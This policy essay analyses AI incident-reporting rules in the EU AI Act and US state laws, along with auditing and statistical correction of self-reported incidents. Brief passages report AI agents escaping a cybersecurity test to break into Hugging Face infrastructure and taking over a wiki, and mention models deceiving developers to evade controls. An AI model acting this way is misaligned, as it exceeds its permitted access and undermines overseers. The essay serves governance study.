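Article 26(5) of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for such products. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on incident reporting interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

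Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and the Act also sets final deadlines for reporting.

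| What happened | When the report is due | Latest date after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| A death | As soon as the provider or deployer establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | Immediately after the provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days |

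A *widespread infringement* is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states at once.

The outer limits may not guard against a provider that never decides whether its system was involved. They run from the day someone becomes aware of the serious incident, and an event counts as one only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore argue that its 15 days never started, because it never concluded that its system was involved. A regulator could reply that the limit applies "in any event", words that would mean little if the provider's own doubts could suspend the limit.

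The Act doesn't say how probable a link must be to count as reasonably likely. Suspicion is enough after a death, which suggests that lawmakers wanted more than suspicion for other harms. Two providers with the same evidence might decide differently if one reports at a probability of 10% and the other waits for 50%.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. The draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. A provider that answers in time keeps its duties, even if it says only that its product is working normally. The deployer must still notify the authority of any serious incident it has identified, but it may decide that there was no incident after a confident reply from the people who built the system.

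### Indirect causes and preserved evidence

The draft guidance makes it harder to avoid a report by blaming a person. According to Freshfields, an AI output can trigger reporting even if it contributed to the harm through a human decision, as long as people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. One of the Commission's examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a condition goes undetected. Under the draft, the fact that the nurse at our hypothetical hospital made the final decision would not by itself rule out a report.

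The hospital's case may fall outside most of Article 73 for another reason. If its triage software is a medical device, the Act limits the article's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. The missed heart attack would then come under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own reporting procedure.

Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include replacing the components involved, overwriting datasets and modifying log files. An investigator would need the original components, datasets and logs to rerun the old version on the same inputs. But the ban covers only investigations, so a provider that updates its model every two weeks might replace the version at fault before anyone suspects it.

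In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not published it a few days before that date. The 24-hour reading and the treatment of indirect causes are therefore best taken as the Commission's provisional views.

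### What the postponement means for Article 73

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. They include the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the test for whether a system is high-risk.

Article 73 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, because it is not on the list of postponed rules. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. The most plausible reading is that Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, likewise included incident reporting among the delayed rules when it described the lawmakers' provisional deal.

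Some systems may be exempt from the duty for longer. The amended Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A provider that regularly updates an old hiring tool will have to judge whether the updates add up to a significant change, and it has a reason to conclude that they don't.

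### A hiring tool that rejects qualified women

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer starts using a new tool that screens résumés. Forty men and 40 women with equally good qualifications apply for jobs as store managers. The tool recommends 12 of the men and eight of the women, and recruiters interview only those 20 people. The table shows the judgments that can keep a report of this from reaching a regulator.

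| Question | Who judges it | What can stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool high-risk? | Provider | It decides that the tool does only minor preparatory work |
| Is there a problem? | Retailer | Nobody compares the results for men and women |
| Did the tool cause the gap? | Retailer | It attributes the gap to chance or to differences in experience |
| Was there a serious breach of rights affecting many people? | Retailer, then provider | Each looks only at one employer's applicants |
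| Did recruiters use the tool in a foreseeable way? | Retailer, then provider | The provider says the retailer misused it |
| Is a causal link at least reasonably likely? | Provider | It blames the job description or the recruiters |

A single retailer can easily dismiss the gap as chance. If the tool were fair and recommended a quarter of each group on average, more than one in three such hiring rounds would still show a difference of four or more people. If 50 of the provider's customers had the same results, the tool would have recommended 600 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. But the provider will see the pattern only if it receives data on applicants' sex or if customers pass on weak suspicions. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to report an incident it has "identified", and a small employer may never have enough applicants to identify this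 one.

The answer also changes if the retailer considers one woman's complaint instead of the whole group. The tool rejects 80% of women and 70% of equally qualified men. If an unbiased tool would have rejected 70% of the women too, Dawid and Musio's formula puts the probability that the bias caused a given woman's rejection between 12.5% (1 − 0.70/0.80) and 37.5% (0.30/0.80). The retailer could correctly tell every rejected woman that she would probably have been rejected anyway. Yet across the 50 customers, at least 200 women would have missed an interview because of the bias.

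The draft guidance avoids part of this problem by focusing on patterns. According to Freshfields, violations of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are serious and affect many people, and one of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. However, a retailer that has rejected 32 women may not consider that many people, while a provider that adds up all its customers' results would count 1,600. If those customers are in several countries, the violation may be a widespread infringement, which the provider must report within two days instead of 15.

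Because deployers must notify the authority as well as the provider, a retailer that is convinced there was a serious incident can report it to the authority even if the provider disagrees. This duty doesn't help if the retailer never compares the results for men and women.

### Rules for the largest AI developers

Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

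OpenAI also sent the Commission a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a compliance trainer points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the damage hardly looks like serious harm to property. A company with discretion can therefore report more than the law requires, as well as less. Hennis thinks a voluntary code that OpenAI signed made reporting easier, because under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny at the time, so its choice is weak evidence about what a little-known provider would do.

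The main American laws on AI incidents also bind developers of frontier models, not the organizations that use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers deaths and injuries that result from a loss of control over a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls counts too, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Most of these definitions require the developer to establish a causal connection between the model and an injury or worse, which is a very high threshold.

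The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, as far as is publicly known. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the public can report incidents to the same office. Someone outside a company who knows about an incident can therefore report it even if the company considers it too minor.

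New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (2026). When Governor Hochul signed the law, her office said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Such a deadline can speed up the paperwork without making the developer reach that determination any sooner. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three would require our retailer to report its hiring tool.

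Nobody has published a count of the reports received under these laws. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will instead write an annual anonymized summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first summary is due in January 2027. In Europe, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This suggests that the reports the Commission already had did not give a reliable total.

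In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They support SB 53's general approach, in which developers disclose evidence and public bodies check it. That approach works poorly when a developer judges that an event was not an incident, because the developer then discloses nothing to check.

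### Colorado and the voluntary frameworks

As originally passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act required ordinary deployers to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. This is stricter about cause than the EU's "reasonable likelihood", and our retailer, with only a suspicion, would have had nothing to report. The law partly made up for this by requiring deployers to review each system for discrimination every year, so they could not simply avoid looking. Colorado's lawmakers later postponed the law and debated changing it, so the 2024 text illustrates a causal trigger but may not describe deployers' current duties.

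Voluntary frameworks rely even more on the deployer's own assessment. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST, the US standards agency, asks organizations to estimate the likelihood and size of each system's impacts, decide which risks to address, and document incidents. It recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. But an organization can follow the framework without showing its estimates to any outsider.

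The OECD's common reporting framework (2025) standardizes what an organization reports after an incident. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The European Commission wants EU reporting to align with it where possible. Shared categories would let regulators combine reports from different countries, but hospitals in France and Canada could still differ in how readily they suspect that their software contributed to a harm.

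### The case for causal triggers

With a causal trigger, regulators receive far fewer irrelevant reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 delayed diagnoses, the regulator would receive 49 reports, 30 of them about delays the triage software contributed to. If hospitals had to report every delayed diagnosis that occurred while the software was in use, the regulator would receive 1,000 reports, only 50 of them about delays it contributed to.

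At two hours per report, the regulator would need 98 hours for the first set and 2,000 for the second. The extra 1,902 hours would find the 20 contributions the hospitals had missed, at about 95 hours each. That may be a good use of time for missed heart attacks, but not for misdirected invoices. The calculation also favors the event trigger by assuming that two hours per report is enough to tell which 50 cases matter, which may not be true.

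Reports also take the deployer's time. A hospital that has to file hundreds may assign them to someone who copies the same text into each. With fewer to file, a physician can spend an afternoon on each one and explain why the software probably contributed.

Some harms also lack an obvious event to report. A car crash is a clear event, and the US vehicle order lists the outcomes that make one reportable. But a hiring tool rejects people as part of its normal work, and most of those rejections are correct. A regulator that wants specific events to trigger reports about hiring tools must first define those events.

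### The case for event triggers

That regulator could define the event statistically. For instance, an employer might have to report any quarter in which it used a screening tool and the selection rate for one sex fell below 80% of the rate for the other. Our retailer's ratio is 20/30, or 67%, so it would report without deciding whether the tool caused the gap.

The main difficulty is false alarms in small samples. If a fair tool recommends 25% of all applicants, an employer with 200 male and 200 female applicants per quarter would cross the 80% line by chance in about one quarter out of five. With 1,000 of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The rule could apply only to large employers, or it could require the provider to combine its customers' results, which would also reveal patterns that no single customer could see.

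An event trigger removes several of the judgments in the hiring table. The retailer would not have to judge whether the tool caused the gap, and the provider could not withhold a report by blaming the recruiters. A regulator could also check compliance more easily, because an inspector can recalculate a selection rate from the retailer's records but cannot reconstruct what the retailer believed caused the gap.

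Event triggers also produce more useful statistics, because a count of defined events depends less on how readily staff blame the system. If the law also requires deployers to report how often they use each system, a regulator can calculate a rate and compare hospitals that use triage software with similar ones that don't. The vehicle order does not require reports of mileage, the equivalent measure of use.

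The reports would still have to help investigators find causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al.) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make these available to investigators. A deployer can supply most of this without judging what caused the incident. The voluntary code that OpenAI signed takes a similar approach to events below the legal threshold. Hennis points out that it calls for companies to consider *near misses*, a category the AI Act does not mention, when they reassess risks.

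A two-stage rule could combine these ideas. A defined event would trigger a short factual notice within a few days, and the regulator would then request a causal analysis in cases that looked serious. Article 73 already lets a provider file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but only after someone suspects that the system was involved. Lawmakers could keep this procedure but have the event itself trigger the first report, at least for deaths and other rare harms that are easy to define.

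Another suitable trigger for reporting is an AI agent gaining access to a computer system without the owner's permission. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the four that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, with no dispute over whether anyone was hurt. The company would still have to notice the break-in, and a different trigger would not have helped Anthropic discover the false tip in Philadelphia any sooner.

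## Checking attestations and correcting for their errors

A deployer that knows about a reportable incident still has to decide whether to disclose it. Suppose that disclosure would cost the firm R in higher premiums, lost customers and staff time. If the firm conceals the incident, someone discovers this with probability p, and the firm pays a fine F. A firm that minds only money discloses when

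pF > R

If R is $200,000 and F is $1 million, p has to exceed 20%. A regulator that discovers only one concealed incident in ten would need a fine above $2 million to have the same effect.

This model leaves out a lot. Customers may also leave when they learn of a concealed incident, so a firm caught concealing may pay R as well as F. Concealment then costs p(F + R) on average, and disclosing is cheaper once p exceeds about 17%. The firm acts on its own guess at p, which may be far too low. The manager who signs the form may expect to change jobs before anyone finds out. Some firms also report because they think they should, whatever it costs.

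The most serious omission is that a firm may honestly not know about an incident, and a fine can even discourage it from looking. Suppose a firm sees a 30% chance that its software contributed to an injury, and a $20,000 internal review would settle the question. If the firm does the review and discloses the result, it should expect to pay $20,000 plus 30% of the $200,000 cost of disclosing that its software contributed, or $80,000. If the law punishes only knowing concealment, not looking costs the firm nothing, however large the fine. To change that, lawmakers would have to require the review or penalize firms that fail to look.

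### Income that someone else also reports

Tax returns show how much accuracy can depend on whether anyone else holds the same information. According to the IRS, Americans misreport 1% of their income when a third party, such as an employer, reports most of it to the agency and also withholds tax. The share is 6% when third parties report the income but do not withhold tax. It is 55% when there is little or no outside reporting, as with most sole proprietors' earnings. GAO also finds that accuracy closely follows third-party reporting.

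Taxpayers were not assigned to these groups at random. A self-employed plumber has more chances to hide income than a salaried teacher, but also has messier records and more complicated accounts, so part of the 55% may be honest error. Outside records probably reduce both evasion and error, because a taxpayer who gets a wage statement can copy the right number from it and knows that the IRS already has that number.

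Third parties could report some facts about AI systems, as employers report wages. The vendor of our hypothetical hospital's triage software could tell a regulator how many patients the software scored, and the hospital could then hardly claim to have stopped using the software. But no vendor could report how many heart attacks the nurses would have recognized without it. Third-party reporting can therefore improve a deployer's account of what happened much more than its account of why it happened.

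### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside report is useful only if the outsider has a reason to be accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

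Their two-year experiment randomly assigned half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system. In that system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, and engineers rechecked a sample of those plants near the end of the second year.

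The table shows how often readings exceeded the legal limit in that final round, calculated from the paper's regression results for all pollutants together.

| | Over the limit according to auditors | Over the limit according to rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Plants in the reformed system | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported at most 35% of violations (15.5/44.3, assuming every reported violation was real). The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better auditors.

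Many of the old readings were probably invented. For fine particles and dust, auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors very likely skipped some measurements. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

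Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The reform made the reports more truthful but did not lead more plants to submit an audit. About 70% of plants in the reformed system submitted one each year, compared with 74% of the others in the first year and 64% in the second.

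The old arrangement closely resembles New York City's hiring law, under which employers commission their own bias audits. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates, much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading. The comparison is weaker when a deployer attests that its software did not cause a patient's delayed diagnosis, because a second reviewer of the same file can only offer another opinion about what the nurse would have done without the software.

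### Defense contractors' security scores

American defense contractors' attestations are closer in form to a deployer's, because they are about the company's own systems and a false one can lead to a fraud case. Contractors that handle certain sensitive information have to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements and submit a score, from −203 to 110, for how well they do so. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to a contractor's own score because the contractor generated it.

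For years, hardly anyone checked whether contractors met the requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a 2019 inspector general's report, which found that contractors did not consistently comply and that the department's contracting offices were not verifying compliance. Also in 2019, the department set up a team of government assessors. John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the team, later said that only about 25% of some 300 companies it had assessed met all 110 requirements. Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions* quotes him as saying that the scores companies had submitted themselves were "very, very, very high".

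Ellis was comparing general impressions of two sets of companies, not two scores for each company. A contractor that honestly gave itself 105 would also count among the 75% that fell short. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) says assessors gave priority to companies involved in critical programs, threats or incidents rather than choosing at random, and had assessed 357 by then. The 25% is good evidence that many contractors had gaps, but it is not an estimate for the roughly 20,000 companies that had submitted scores.

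One contractor, MORSECORP, does allow a direct comparison between its own score and an outside consultant's. It gave itself 104 in January 2021. Alston Privacy's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MorseCorp Over Cybersecurity Program* reports that in July 2022 the consultant found that the company had only 22% of the required controls in place and that its real score was −142. The company's security may have changed in those 18 months, but hardly by that much. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company paid that amount to settle allegations that it had billed the government while knowing it did not meet the requirements. The consultant reported the low score even though the company had chosen and paid them. But the consultant's job was to find gaps for the client, whereas an auditor who certifies the client to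 a regulator has more reason to overlook them.

The Department of Defense (DoD) planned to make many contractors hire an accredited outside assessor every three years. Its 2024 rule says that contractors can "shop" for one, which is how Gujarat's plants found lenient auditors. Accreditation might keep lenient assessors out, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2025 that the department had no process to verify that only qualified assessors were authorized. MeriTalk reports an official estimate that compliance would cost a small business $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, and about $388,600 with a self-assessment.

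In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended its requirement for outside cybersecurity assessments of contractors but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Government teams can still evaluate contractors during the pause (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*). In a survey for the security company CyberSheath, self-assessed scores reached a record high, but 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Confidence may have fallen because contractors learned more about what the requirements involve.

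These contractors had an easier question to answer than deployers of AI do. An inspector can see whether a company encrypts its laptops, and nobody has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. But the contractors also had an unusually strong motive to score themselves highly, since they needed the scores to win contracts, so their error rate could be higher or lower than that of a hospital reporting on its software.

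### Correcting a count of reports

If a regulator knows how often attestations are wrong, it can correct the total without knowing which ones are wrong. Reports come from deployers that had an incident and declared it, and from deployers that declared one by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

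true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Imagine 1,000 deployers, of which 100 had an AI-caused incident last year. Sensitivity is 30% and specificity is 99%.

| | Had an incident | Had none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares an incident | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Declares none | 70 | 891 | 961 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The regulator sees 39 reports, a rate of 3.9%. The formula gives (0.039 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.029/0.29, or 10%, which is the true rate.

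The correction can estimate the total number of incidents but cannot identify the 70 deployers that wrongly declared none. An insurer that knows nothing else about a deployer should put the chance of an incident at 10%. If the deployer declares no incident, the chance falls only to 70/961, or about 7.3%. If it declares one, the chance rises to 30/39, or about 77%. An insurer that gives a large discount for a clean declaration therefore gets very little information in return.

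The corrected total also depends heavily on error rates that the regulator may have to guess. Different assumptions about those rates produce very different totals from the same 39 reports.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated share with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 15% |
| 30% | 99% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 6% |
| 30% | 100% | 13% |
| 30% | 97% | 3% |
| 30% | 96% | Below zero |

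Small errors in specificity matter so much because most deployers had no incident. Each percentage point of specificity adds or removes nine false reports, out of only 39 in total. A regulator who gets an impossible estimate, such as a negative rate, can tell that an assumption is probably wrong, but an estimate of 3% looks reasonable even if one is.

Chance adds uncertainty even if the regulator knows both error rates exactly. With the same 100 incidents, the number of reports could easily be 28 or 50 instead of 39, and the formula would then give about 6% or 14%.

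### Auditing the deployers that reported nothing

A regulator can estimate the error rates by auditing deployers, but the audits have to include some deployers that declared no incident. If it audits only the 39 that declared one, it will find the nine false reports but none of the 70 missing ones.

Suppose it audits all 39, plus a random 200 of the other 961. The auditors confirm 30 of the declared incidents and find 15 incidents among the 200. That rate, 7.5%, implies about 72 undeclared incidents among all 961. The estimated total is 102, and the estimated sensitivity is 30/102, or 29%. Because the random sample contained only 15 incidents, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 42%.

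The regulator doesn't need the correction formula for that year, since the audits already provide an estimate of the total. The formula becomes useful the next year, or in a region without audits, if the error rates are the same, which they often won't be.

Error rates can differ between firms. Suppose half of the 1,000 deployers are large firms that declare 50% of their incidents, and half are small firms that declare 10%. In each group, 10% of firms actually had incidents. If the regulator applies the average sensitivity of 30% to both groups, it will estimate that 17% of the large firms had incidents but only 3% of the small ones. It might then send its inspectors to the large firms, which appear to have more incidents only because they report more of them. The random sample should therefore include enough firms of each kind to give separate estimates.

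Error rates can also change over time. If a training campaign raises sensitivity from 30% to 45%, the regulator will receive 54 reports instead of 39. If the regulator still uses 30% in the formula, it will conclude that the share of deployers with incidents rose from 10% to 15%, even though only the reporting changed. Official tax statistics carry the same risk. According to an IRS release reposted by Political Emails, the agency's estimates of unpaid tax for 2022 rely largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

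Random audits may change how deployers report. By auditing 200 of the 961, the regulator gives each firm that declares no incident a 21% chance of an audit. If auditors recognize every concealed incident, the chance of discovery is also 21%, just above the 20% needed in the disclosure example. If they recognize only 70%, it falls to about 15%, and the fine would have to exceed roughly $1.4 million. Missed incidents also make the estimated sensitivity too high. If auditors had found ten incidents among the 200 instead of 15, the regulator would have estimated sensitivity at 38%.

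### Records that make a claim checkable

How much auditors can detect depends on which records the deployer has kept. If our hospital attests that its triage software "caused no serious incidents" last year, an auditor has little to check. The hospital could instead attest that version 4.2 of the software scored 31,000 patients between January and June, that nurses overrode 2,400 of the scores, and that 12 patients with low scores turned out to be having heart attacks. An auditor can check these numbers, then read the 12 files and judge the cause independently.

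To support such a statement, the hospital needs *logs* of every patient's score, including the uneventful cases. Twelve misses would be alarming among 20 heart attacks but much less so among 600. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the hospital may need them for longer because a patient may not complain or sue until much later. To show that nobody has edited a log, the hospital can send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code that reveals nothing about the patients but changes if anyone alters the file.

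*Version records* show which model produced a score, with what settings and instructions. The hospital should record the date of every change, and the vendor should keep old versions so that an auditor can rerun them.

Logs and version records do not show what would have happened without the software. The auditor needs a *comparison group* for that, such as departments that installed the software later. The hospital could also have nurses enter their own urgency rating before they see the software's score. When the software misses a heart attack, the auditor can then see whether the nurse had at first rated the patient as urgent. However, a nurse who knows that a score is coming may take less care over the first rating, and entering it takes time. If nurses did it for a random 5% of patients, the hospital could estimate how often the score changes their decisions, but it would probably have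 no first rating for most of the 12 missed heart attacks.

*Complaint channels* give the auditor evidence that the hospital did not select. They work better if patients know that software helped rank them and can complain to someone outside the department.

These records don't help if the hospital decides what the auditor sees. With proper *auditor access*, the auditor chooses the cases, searches the original logs instead of extracts, and interviews the nurses without their managers present. The Gujarat results suggest that the regulator should also assign the auditor and pay the fee from a common fund. Hospitals and vendors will object, with some justification, on grounds of patient privacy and trade secrets, but an auditor bound to confidentiality can read the files on site without taking copies. A small clinic could not build all this itself, but the vendor could build the logs, the version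 history and the screen for the nurse's first rating into the product, so every clinic using it would keep the same records.
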